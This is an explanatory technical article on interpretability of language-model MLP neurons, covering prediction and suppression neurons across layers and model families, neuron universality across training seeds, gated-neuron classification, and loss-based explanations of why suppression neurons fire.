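Suppose only ten year tokens and ten other tokens are plausible at this position, and the logits are equal within each group. When the neuron is ablated, later layers lower the year logits by 0.3 and don't change the others. The final scale then falls by about 2%, which multiplies every logit by 1.02.

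| Run (invented numbers) | Logit of each year | Logit of each other word | Total probability of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 14.00 | 15.39 | 0.20 |
| Ablation, everything later frozen | 15.00 | 15.39 | 0.40 |
| Later layers respond, scale frozen | 14.70 | 15.39 | 0.33 |
| Later layers and scale respond | 14.99 | 15.69 | 0.33 |

Between the first and last rows of the logit column for years, the rise is 0.99, which matches the predicted 1 only by coincidence. The later layers removed 0.3, and the change of scale added nearly all of it back. Since the change of scale also raised the logits of the other words, it barely affected the probabilities, and the years ended up at 0.33 instead of the predicted 0.40.

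The class probability has to come from the full set of logits in each run because, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out, contributions that add up in logits don't add up in probabilities. The class probability also shows whether the class was likely enough for the change to matter.

The test needs many positions, because a single one is weak evidence. They should come from text that wasn't used to choose the neuron and include moderate activations as well as the highest ones. If the neuron suppresses years, ablating it where it is unusually active should raise the total probability of year tokens. The increase should be larger than the one from ablating random neurons in the same layer with output weight vectors of similar length. It should also be larger than the same ablation's effect on unrelated tokens that are about as common as years.

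## In which layers and which trained models do they appear?

Prediction and suppression neurons are mostly in the second half of the network, with suppression neurons concentrated in the last few layers. Researchers have found this pattern in several model families, although the share of neurons involved varies widely. Most individual neurons would not reappear in a second training run.

### The layer profile

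Gurnee and colleagues studied five copies of GPT-2 medium with the same architecture and training text. Each was trained from a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the other random numbers used in training. For each of the 24 layers, the researchers computed the kurtosis and skew of every neuron's cosine similarities with the token vectors, and plotted percentiles of both.

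Prediction neurons become steadily more common after about the halfway point of the network. At the very end, there is an abrupt shift towards a much larger number of suppression neurons. The pattern is nearly the same in all five copies of the model, so it doesn't depend on a particular set of starting weights.

Few prediction and suppression neurons appear in the first half of the layers, partly because the classification detects only neurons that act directly on the vocabulary. It could miss an early neuron that causes later layers to suppress years. The profile therefore shows where neurons write predictions and suppressions into the residual stream, which may be well after the model has computed that a year is likely. This limitation is a less likely explanation for the late switch from prediction to suppression, because the same calculation identifies both types.

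Gurnee and colleagues ran the same analysis on five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same pattern as in GPT-2. Pythia models have separate input and output embedding matrices, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. This suggests that the late surge of suppression neurons in GPT-2 is not a side effect of tied embeddings.

This rules out tying as a necessary cause, but not as an influence on the number of suppression neurons in GPT-2, because the Pythia models differ in other ways too. They were trained on the Pile, a varied collection of texts, whereas the GPT-2 copies were trained on web pages. Pythia also runs the attention and MLP blocks of a layer in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them one after the other. These differences strengthen the evidence that the profile is general, since it appears in both families despite them.

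### Other model families

The June 2025 version of Lad and colleagues' study covers 16 models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint, are most common at roughly 85% of the model's depth and become scarcer in the last 10%, where suppression neurons come to outnumber them. In a 24-layer model, the peak would be near layer 20 and the decline in the last two or three layers.

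The order in which the two types of neuron appear varies much less between models than their share of a layer. In the best-performing Phi models, prediction neurons reach nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%. According to Lad and colleagues, these shares are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. That would put GPT-2's peaks at about 2 to 3% of a layer for prediction neurons and slightly more for suppression neurons.

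They did not isolate the reasons for these differences, but training data is the most likely cause of the one between Phi-1 and Phi-1.5. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons, even though both models have 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers. Microsoft trained Phi-1 mainly on code and added textbook-style prose for Phi-1.5.

Some of the variation between model families may arise because kurtosis depends on vocabulary size. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, against GPT-2's 50,257. A neuron that raises 350 tokens equally and leaves the rest alone has a kurtosis of about 141 in a vocabulary of 50,000 and about 364 in one of 128,000. A fixed cutoff is therefore easier to pass in the larger vocabulary, unless the class of tokens the neuron raises grows with it. Vocabulary size can't explain how Phi differs from GPT-2, because their vocabularies are about the same size.

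The Llama and Qwen counts are also weaker evidence about suppression. Lad and colleagues use the sign of the skew to tell promoting neurons from suppressing ones, which isn't enough for gated neurons because their activations can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze used a different method on the late layers of 12 gated models, comparing what neurons read with what they write. They also found a shift with depth, from reinforcing what a neuron detects towards removing it.

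The profile is consistent with how the model's prediction changes across layers, as measured with the logit lens. Lad and colleagues compared the prediction at each layer with the final one using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence falls fastest where prediction neurons are becoming more common. In the last 10% of layers, prediction neurons become less common but the divergence keeps falling, sometimes faster than before, so they proposed a separate final stage associated with suppression. The lengths of the MLP outputs also grow towards the end in all 16 models, so the late layers can change the stream more than you would expect from so few layers. However, these are correlations across layers, and many other things also change with depth.

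Training creates at least part of this structure. Avrahamy and colleagues found that high kurtosis becomes concentrated in the middle and final layers during OLMo-2 7B's training. Their result doesn't show whether promotion or suppression develops first.

### Matching individual neurons

Two models could have the same proportion of suppression neurons in every layer even if no suppression neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. For example, one model might suppress years with three neurons that each respond to different cues, and the other with five neurons that respond to still other cues.

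Gurnee and colleagues looked for counterparts by comparing when neurons fire. They ran all five copies of GPT-2 medium on the same 100 million tokens from the Pile. For each neuron in one copy, model *a*, they computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the other four copies, and kept the highest correlation from each copy. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relationship.

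A high correlation alone doesn't establish a match. With 98,304 candidates, the best is likely to show some correlation even if no real counterpart exists. Information that one neuron carries in the first model may also be spread over a whole layer in the second. The researchers therefore built a baseline by multiplying the activations in each layer by a random matrix. This replaces the layer's 4,096 neurons with 4,096 random mixtures of them, a roughly rotated version of the same layer. The mixtures draw on the same activity, but no mixture corresponds to a single neuron. The score is the difference between the best neuron and the best mixture, averaged over the other four models:

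excess correlation = average over models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a mixture)

For example, suppose that a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.82, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.78, an average of 0.81, and that the best random mixtures average 0.22. Its excess correlation is 0.59. If another neuron's best matches average 0.60 but the best random mixtures average 0.35, its excess is only 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

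Few neurons pass:

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

(The paper's text gives 1.23% for GPT-2 medium, but its own count works out at 1.27%. The counts for the two smaller models follow from the percentages.)

A universal neuron in GPT-2 medium that has a close counterpart in one copy of the model usually has one in all of them. The highest of its four correlations exceeds the lowest by only 0.105 on average. The counterparts also tend to lie at a similar depth.

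Gurnee and colleagues suggest, without settling the question, that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. They cite earlier evidence that larger models have fewer neurons that researchers can describe well. The two GPT-2 models fit this idea, since the smaller one has more universal neurons even in absolute terms. But Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons and layers as GPT-2 small and less than a third as many universal neurons, so something other than size must explain that gap. Possible causes include the training text, the method of encoding positions, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), which GPT-2 small used and Pythia-160M did not.

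### Which universal neurons act on predictions?

Many universal neurons are not directly involved in predicting or suppressing tokens. The most common type fires when the current token is a particular word or part of a word, and most neurons of this type are in the first two layers. But Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all universal neurons in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

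However, many neurons with a clear effect on the vocabulary seem to have no close counterpart in another copy of the model. The 1,253 universal neurons average 52 per layer, and a good part of them are in the early layers. The comparison with Phi implies that prediction or suppression neurons make up 2 to 3% of a late GPT-2 layer, which would be 80 to 120 neurons of one type in a layer of 4,096. Comparing these two counts gives only a rough picture, because they come from separately trained versions of GPT-2 and may use different cutoffs.

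Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons also have larger weights and a strongly negative input bias, so they are usually inactive but occasionally activate strongly. This is expected of neurons that respond to one specific pattern. Most other neurons have inputs that roughly follow a bell curve.

The matching procedure uses only activations, so it can show that two neurons fire on the same text but not that they affect the same tokens in the same direction. A neuron that promotes years and one that suppresses them could correlate strongly if both fire whenever a year is plausible. Since the five copies share a vocabulary, comparing the logit effects of matched neurons token by token would show whether their effects agree.

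### Emergence during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through training in five copies of GPT-2 small. The first version, from August 2025, uses three checkpoints (saved states of the model partway through training), and the latest, from November 2025, uses five. The latest version reports the greatest stability in "early and deeper layers", while the first version's abstract names only the deeper layers. The detailed figures below come from the first version.

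The researchers computed excess correlations on 5 million tokens, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, or 25, 50 and 75% of the full run. They compared one reference model with each of the other four separately, then averaged the resulting shares:

| Training steps | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
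| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The trend is the same at every threshold, but the choice of threshold affects the share far more than the stage of training does. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 more than quadruples the share, while tripling the training steps raises it by about a fifth. At a threshold of 0.5, the share at the first checkpoint is already 83% of the share at the last, so most of the growth happened before 100,000 steps. Its timing can't be determined from these three checkpoints. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found, because they averaged over the four comparisons before applying the threshold and used 20 times as much text.

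Nandan and colleagues define persistence as the probability that a neuron that is universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one. Persistence is above 80% overall and consistently above 90% in layers 10 and 11, the last two of the model's 12 layers. The middle layers are less stable. Suppression neurons should be most common in the last layers, but the researchers did not study them separately from other universal neurons. A neuron could also stay universal while changing what it does, if its counterparts changed with it.

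Their ablation results provide even less evidence about suppression. Setting all the universal neurons to zero substantially changed the model's predictions and raised its loss, the standard measure of prediction error. When the team did this one layer at a time, the first layer had by far the largest effect, which could dominate the overall result and hide whatever the late neurons contribute.

The comparison with other neurons is hard to accept as described. According to the first version, zeroing all non-universal neurons barely changed the predictions. Those are about 94% of the model's neurons, yet Lad and colleagues found that deleting a single layer noticeably changes many of GPT-2's predictions. The contrast would be easier to believe if the control group was actually a smaller sample of neurons, but its meaning would then depend on the sample's size and which layers the neurons came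 from.

### What a change of seed leaves untested

Comparing seeds is the easiest test of universality, because the five copies of GPT-2 share an architecture, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training text. Gurnee and colleagues chose these conditions to get a rough upper bound on the similarity to expect between models that differ more. If all five copies learn to suppress years because their training text contains many dates, their agreement is better evidence about the text than about transformers. Testing this would require copies with the same architecture trained on different text, and ideally others with a different architecture trained on the same text.

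The 16 models in Lad and colleagues' study differ in architecture, data and other factors all at once, and each size is represented by one trained model. The results are evidence for a recurring layer profile, but they can't show how much that profile would change if, say, Llama 3.2 were retrained with a different seed. The study also doesn't match individual neurons between models. Matching them across model families is difficult because different tokenizers split the same text at different places, so the activations don't line up position by position. Comparing output weights would avoid part of this problem, because researchers could check whether each model has a neuron that suppresses years, for example, without requiring the neurons to fire on identical tokens.

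The main obstacle to comparing larger models is the computation required. Comparing two copies of GPT-2 medium involves nearly 10 billion pairs of neurons. Two copies of OLMo-7B would involve about 13 times as many, and someone would first have to train the second copy. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing only neurons in neighbouring layers, where they found most of the closest matches. This would take much less computation but would miss any neuron whose counterpart is in a more distant layer.

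## Do the categories hold for gated neurons?

The categories hold only in part. A gated neuron's output weights still show which tokens it acts on, but the weights alone don't show whether it promotes or suppresses them, because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. This matters for most current models because, according to *Prox* (2026), gated designs have largely replaced the older kind, and the most common one, SwiGLU, is in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. OLMo also uses SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close variant called GeGLU.

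### Two readings and their product

A neuron in GPT-2 takes one dot product with the normalized residual stream *x*. A gated neuron takes two, using separate sets of input weights, and multiplies them after passing one through a nonlinear function:

activation = Swish(g) × ℓ, where g = w_gate · x and ℓ = w_lin · x

Here g is the gate reading and ℓ is the linear reading. Swish(g) is g ÷ (1 + *e*^(−g)). It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. Gemma instead uses GELU, which has a similar shape and is also used in GPT-2. The gate therefore mainly controls how much of the linear reading gets through, and the linear reading can have either sign.

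Suppose that the dot product of a neuron's output weights with a token's vector is −0.1. In GPT-2 we would call this suppression, because the neuron can only fire strongly in the positive direction. In a SwiGLU model, the effect depends on both readings:

| Gate reading | Linear reading | Activation | Effect on the token's logit, before normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.64 | −0.26 |
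| 2 | −1.5 | −2.64 | +0.26 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −0.36 | +0.04 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

In the second row, Swish(2) is 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × (−1.5) = −2.64. The output weight for the token is also negative, so the neuron promotes the token. The lower two rows show the same reversal with the gate closed, but the effects are about seven times smaller.

The sign of a gated neuron's output weights is partly arbitrary. If we reverse the sign of both the linear input weights and the output weights, the activation also changes sign, so the neuron adds exactly the same vector to the stream. But its list of most promoted tokens becomes its list of most suppressed tokens. We can't do the same with the gate weights, because Swish responds differently to positive and negative inputs.

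The variance and kurtosis tests therefore work as well as before, but the sign of the skew no longer separates prediction neurons from suppression neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both in questions about who wrote a Gospel and in unrelated questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. When the neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds its output weights with the sign flipped. Anyone who looked only at the top of its token list would miss "John".

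### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by comparing the output weights with both sets of input weights. The comparison shows whether a neuron adds to a direction that it detects in the stream or reduces it. Leaving normalization aside, the neuron's output changes its own linear reading by:

change in ℓ = Swish(g) × ℓ × (w_lin · w_out)

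If the gate is open and the last factor is positive, the change has the same sign as ℓ, so the neuron pushes the reading further from zero. If the last factor is negative, the neuron pulls the reading back towards zero. Reversing the signs of w_lin and w_out together leaves this factor unchanged, so unlike the skew, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of signs.

Gerstner and Schütze use cosines instead of dot products, and count a cosine as high if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The shares in the table are for OLMo-7B:

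| Class | Cosine of linear and output weights | Cosine of gate and output weights | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 6.8% |
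| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | 54.6% |

(The shares include neurons that the paper marks as atypical, because the cosine between their two sets of input weights doesn't fit the pure form of the class.)

An enrichment neuron adds to a direction that both readings detect, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the conditional forms, the gate detects a different direction, and its response determines whether the change happens. A proportional-change neuron adds or removes some of the direction that its gate detects, and the amount depends on a different direction. An orthogonal-output neuron writes a direction that neither reading detects.

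The boundaries are less sharp than these descriptions suggest. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 still counts as "orthogonal", even though two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016. Gerstner and Schütze expected a cluster of truly orthogonal neurons around zero and didn't find one. They also found hardly any cosines close to 1 or −1, so most of the neurons they call enriching add something related to what they detect, not an exact copy of it.

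The two sets of input weights are nearly orthogonal in most neurons, but they can still respond to the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. If a neuron used (1, 0) for both sets of weights, both dot products with the input would be positive for half of all possible inputs. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both are positive for only a quarter, so the neuron detects the concept more precisely.

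### The pattern across 12 models

Gerstner and Schütze applied the classification to 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the median cosine between linear input weights and output weights is highest in the early-middle layers and falls below zero towards the last layers. Conditional enrichment is the most common class among early-middle neurons that write along a direction they read. In the last layers, fewer neurons fit any of the four enrichment and depletion classes, and a larger share of those that do are depletion neurons.

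In Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers treat as representative, a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal-output class. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class.

Some models depart from this pattern. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, then almost disappear until they become common again around layers 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons make up 17% of layer 9, just after the middle of the model, which is an unusually large share. In the last layer of some models, a cluster of neurons close to conditional enrichment appears alongside the depletion neurons.

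These findings are all about weights. The researchers suggest that enrichment in the early-middle layers adds related concepts to the stream, such as a country's capital, and that late depletion removes information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They ran no ablations to test either idea, and a negative cosine alone can't show that a neuron erases an earlier component's output.

They also contrast their result with GPT-2, where Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with opposed input and output weights mainly in earlier layers. This difference may depend on which neurons are counted. Oh and colleagues measured every neuron in GPT-2 small and found that the share with a negative dot product between input and output weights rises with depth in that model too. Both findings can be true if the most strongly opposed neurons are in early layers and weaker opposition is more common in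 later ones.

In September 2026, Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze published a successor, *Weakening Neurons*. According to Oh and colleagues, the paper uses the same cosine to classify neurons as strengthening or weakening, and compares them with mismatched pairs of input and output weights. This comparison gives a better estimate of what would occur by chance than a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

### Depletion is not the same as suppression

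Depletion neurons and suppression neurons barely overlap in OLMo-7B, although both seem to take something away. Of the 410 neurons that Gerstner and Schütze class as suppression neurons, 206 are proportional-change neurons, 203 have orthogonal output and one is a conditional depletion neuron. The depletion classes include 274 of the 1,319 prediction neurons.

The two schemes classify neurons by different properties. A depletion neuron counteracts whatever it detects, which may be the absence of a token. If the residual stream points away from "these", a neuron that counters this raises the logit of "these".

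The labels "prediction" and "suppression" are also less secure here than in GPT-2. Gerstner and Schütze assign them by multiplying the skew by the cosine between the two sets of input weights. If the cosine is positive, the two sets should usually give readings of the same sign, so the activation would be positive and the skew would keep its usual meaning. A negative cosine reverses the skew's sign. Reversing the linear and output weights together flips the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. But the rule is only a guess at the activation's typical sign, and they say it isn't very trustworthy.

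### Six neurons in OLMo-7B

We can check the rule against six neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined one by one, using about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. They took one from each class, choosing neurons with very high kurtosis. All six are in the last four of the model's 32 layers, and the number before the point gives the layer, counting from zero. The token lists, cosines and classes come from the weights, and the activations come from running the model:

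| Neuron | Class | Token | Label from the weights | Strongest activation | What it does to the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | Enrichment | review | Prediction | 13.75 | Promotes |
| 28.9766 | Conditional enrichment | well | Prediction | 18.63 | Promotes |
| 31.9634 | Depletion | again | Prediction | 5.12 | Suppresses |
| 29.10900 | Conditional depletion | these | Prediction | 12.79 | Promotes |
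| 30.10972 | Proportional change | when | Prediction | −6.14 | Promotes |
| 29.4180 | Orthogonal output | there | Suppression | 14.41 | Promotes |

The label doesn't match the strongest activation in two of the six neurons. Six hand-picked neurons aren't enough to estimate how often the labels are wrong across the whole model, but these six were chosen because they were unusually clear.

The two enrichment neurons are the easiest to understand. The "review" neuron fires most strongly after the description of an e-book, where a section of reviews often follows. The "well" neuron fires on "Oh" when "Oh, well" makes sense. In both cases the residual stream already points towards the token, and the neuron pushes it further in that direction.

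The "these" neuron promotes its token too, despite belonging to a depletion class. Both of its readings respond to words like "today" and "nowadays" and to the absence of "these". It activates most strongly at the end of a clause about social media tools that come and go, where "these days" would be a natural continuation. It also shows how arbitrary the cutoff is. The cosine between its gate and output weights is −0.4992, and a value 0.0008 lower would have moved it from conditional depletion to depletion.

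The "when" neuron promotes "when" through negative activations, because its output weights point away from that word. Its gate opens if "when" is absent from the stream, and its linear reading becomes more negative as words about time become more likely, which makes the activation negative. If time words are also absent, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further, though the strongest such activation was only 2.67. Any single label therefore describes only one of the neuron's two effects.

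The "there" neuron is the clearest suppression neuron by its weights, yet it promotes "there" most strongly after "here or". The rule predicts the activation's sign from the sign of the cosine between the neuron's two sets of input weights. It failed here because that cosine is close to zero (−0.027, less than twice the typical size for random vectors). Many of the other suppression labels may be just as poorly supported, since nearly all of those neurons are in classes where the two sets of input weights are often only weakly aligned.

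### The "again" neuron

The "again" neuron, 31.9634, is in the last layer, so no later neuron can change its effect. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) re-examined it in *GLUScope*, using a tool that records how often each of the four sign combinations occurs and which texts produce them. *GLUScope* lists "again" at the top of the neuron's output weights, while the 2025 paper lists it at the bottom, because the signs of the linear and output weights are both reversed. The two reversals cancel out, so the neuron behaves the same way.

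The neuron usually suppresses "again", because its gate reading is positive and its linear reading negative at 67.7% of positions. This is unexpected because, with the signs used in the new paper, both sets of input weights point away from "again", so the two readings should usually agree and give positive activations that promote it. Where this suppression is strongest, the next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze suggested in 2025 that the neuron stops "again" from competing with these similar adverbs, but they haven't tested this by ablating the neuron.

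At another 17.3% of positions, both readings are negative. Their product is positive, so the neuron promotes "again". It does this most strongly where the word is correct or plausible, such as after "once". These activations never exceed 1.58. Swish can't go below about −0.28, so even an activation of 1.58 requires a linear reading of −5.7 or lower.

The remaining 15% of positions have a positive linear reading and show no obvious pattern. When both readings are positive, the activation can reach 3.48, for example on the word "door" before "often". A list of the neuron's highest positive activations would therefore contain seemingly random texts and omit the readable cases, because their activations are too weak.

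This is a problem for any method that splits a neuron only by the sign of its activation. Some researchers call each sign a pole, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that about 90% of poles have one main function. The positive pole of the "again" neuron includes activations where both readings are positive and activations where both are negative, but only those with two negative readings make sense to a reader. Treating the four sign combinations separately avoids mixing these activations.

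### When the gate is closed

Closed gates also affect the 12-model result. In the formula for the change in ℓ, a negative gate reading makes Swish(g) negative, so a neuron whose weights indicate enrichment slightly depletes what it detects, and vice versa. The effect on the result depends on how often gates are closed.

GLUScope's data on OLMo-7B show that the higher the cosine between a neuron's linear and output weights, the less often its gate reading is positive. Enrichment neurons, which have a high cosine, therefore tend to have their gate closed more often, and while it is closed they do the opposite of what their class suggests.

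Oh and colleagues measured the consequences in OLMo-1B. They used real text to calculate how each neuron's activation responds on average to small changes in the stream, then checked whether the neuron's output weights point with or against the direction it responds to. In the first layer, 99.5% of neurons appear to reinforce what they detect when judged by their weights alone, but 99.5% oppose it when the observed activations are included.

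The disagreement developed during training. At first, the two methods gave the same sign for 80% of neurons in the early layers. By the end, they agreed on 17%, and the share of these neurons with gates closed on average had risen from 18% to 84%. When Oh and colleagues left out contributions from positions with a negative gate reading, agreement rose to 90 to 92% in every gated model they tested. In similar ungated models they trained for comparison, agreement was 96 to 99% without any correction.

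The positive median cosine in early layers therefore indicates fairly well what those neurons do when their gates are open, but not how they respond on average. The late-layer results are better supported, at least in OLMo-1B, where both methods find about the same share of opposing neurons in the last two layers.

Activations with a closed gate are usually small, so they might not matter much to the output, but the evidence is mixed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. According to inneratom-ai, keeping the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected parts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But when inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in Gemma 3 models, which use all their neurons on every token, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its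 neurons and the largest 21.5%. Neither experiment separated weak activations by sign.

In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax (2025)*, setting negative readings to zero in a small group of neurons damaged the model's grammar, which is causal evidence that models use the part of the activation function below zero. The experiment doesn't show that prediction or suppression neurons are in that group. The closest evidence for those is still the "again" neuron. Ablating it only where both of its readings are negative would show whether the model needs it to produce "once again".

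## Why do suppression neurons fire when the suppressed token is likely?

The most likely reason is that suppression neurons correct overestimates. If the rest of the network makes years too probable, for example, the excess is largest where a year is a plausible next token, so a neuron that corrects it has to fire there. The arithmetic of the training loss supports this explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it.

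### Firing before a year

Gurnee and colleagues took GPT-2 medium neurons that lower the logits of years and sorted their activations by the token that came next in the text. The neurons fired far more often when that token was a year, such as "1970", than when it was anything else, even though firing in those cases made the correct token less likely. The researchers think the neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain.

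An example with invented numbers shows how both descriptions can be true. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the context makes a year plausible at 100 positions, and a year follows at 60 of them. Years also appear at 20 other positions, where the context didn't make them plausible. A neuron that fires at exactly the 100 plausible positions fires before 60 of the 80 years (75%) and before 40 of the 9,920 other tokens (0.4%). It is almost 190 times as likely to fire before a year as before any other token, but 40% of its activations still come before something else.

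Sorting activations by the next token therefore shows that the neuron responds to contexts where years occur, but not whether the model would overestimate years there without the neuron.

### Why suppression can lower the loss

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is measured in nats. If a neuron lowers the logits of all years equally, it doesn't change the relative odds of different years, so we can work out its effect from the total probability of years.

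Suppose that earlier layers give years a probability of 0.9 in some kind of context, but a year follows only 60% of the time. The expected loss is:

−0.6 × ln 0.9 − 0.4 × ln 0.1 = 0.98 nats

To lower the probability that the next token is a year from 0.9 to 0.6, a suppression neuron has to divide the odds by 6, from 9:1 to 1.5:1. It does this by lowering the logits of years by ln 6, or about 1.79.

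| What comes next | How often | Loss without suppression | Loss with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 60% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Something else | 40% | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The neuron increases the loss by 0.4 nats in 60% of cases and reduces it by 1.4 nats in the other 40%. The reduction is larger because the loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

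The slope of the expected loss with respect to the class's logit is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the class and *q* is how often the class occurs. Here the slope is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so lowering the logit reduces the loss until *p* falls to 0.6. Lowering it further raises the loss, and lowering it by more than about 3.4 in total would leave the loss higher than with no suppression.

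The same slope explains why such a neuron would stay inactive where years are unlikely. If years have a probability of 0.001, dividing their odds by 6 can lower the loss by at most 0.0008 nats, so training puts almost no pressure on the neuron to fire.

Training could also fix the overestimate by weakening the neurons that promote years, but this would be a cruder correction. Suppose the earlier layers give years a probability of 0.9 in two equally common kinds of context, and years follow 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. If the model can't tell the two apart, its best option is a probability of 0.75 in both, for an average loss of 0.56. A suppression neuron that fires only in the second kind lowers the average loss to 0.50. A promoting neuron that fired only in the first kind could do equally well, so the example explains why suppression is useful but not why training would prefer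 it. One possible reason is that activations in GPT-2 can't go far below zero. A neuron that promotes years therefore can't lower their probability much when the context makes a year unlikely, and the model needs other neurons for that.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a more general form of this argument. It connects calibration to local loss optimality, the condition that no simple adjustment to the model's probabilities would lower the loss. The connection depends on cross-entropy training, so the theory does not predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. If suppression neurons exist to calibrate the base model, they may be badly adjusted in the assistant. The experiments on year neurons used only base models, so they do not test this.

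### Several estimates of the same thing

Gurnee and colleagues take the firing pattern as further evidence for their ensemble hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the neurons that promote or suppress years compute partly independent estimates, and the sum of these estimates is better calibrated than any single one.

How much an ensemble helps depends on how independent the errors are. If *n* estimates each have a typical error of *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is:

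s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

The residual stream adds contributions instead of averaging them, but training can scale the output weights to the same effect. If four neurons each have a typical error of 1.2 logits and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.6 logits. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 0.95 logits, and adding more neurons cannot bring it below 0.85. Neurons in the same model read nearly the same residual stream, so their errors could easily be correlated.

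Gurnee and colleagues list other reasons why a model might have several neurons for one feature. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Some neurons may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Others may respond to the same common patterns but to different rare ones. Few neurons have near-identical weights, which fits this last explanation as well as it fits an ensemble.

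Lad and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 XL with the suffix "-ing". They gave the model 24-token contexts, half of them followed by a token ending in "-ing". They then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to distinguish the two halves. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model's own predictions. Probes that combined several neurons were more accurate than any single-neuron probe, and sometimes more accurate than the model.

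The single-neuron result partly extends the observation about years to another class and a larger model. A suppression neuron's activation carries a lot of information about whether "-ing" comes next, but a probe would work equally well if the neuron fired less before "-ing" instead of more, so the probe's success doesn't show which of the two happens.

The combined result is weaker evidence for an ensemble. A classifier with more inputs usually does better, and a probe can combine information that the model never combines. The probes' advantage over the model may not mean much either, because they were trained on a sample in which half the examples ended in "-ing", while the model was trained on ordinary text, where that suffix is much rarer.

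Gurnee and colleagues did not ablate the year neurons or measure whether their errors are independent. To test the calibration claim, researchers could ablate the suppressing neurons, collect the positions where those neurons would have fired, and group the positions by the total probability the ablated model gives to years. If the explanation is right, years should follow less often than the ablated model predicts, and restoring the neurons should remove most of this overestimate. To test the ensemble claim, researchers could restore the neurons one at a time and in groups. Each added neuron should improve the estimate, but the gains should shrink at a rate that depends on how correlated the neurons' errors are.

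### Sharpening and flattening

Lad and colleagues give the suppression neurons a different job. They propose that a model's layers fall into four overlapping stages:

- In *detokenization*, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- In *feature engineering*, the layers up to about the middle work out what the text means, with little progress towards a prediction.
- In *prediction ensembling*, prediction neurons turn those features into likely next tokens.
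- In *residual sharpening*, the last layers remove features that are no longer needed and would add noise to the prediction.

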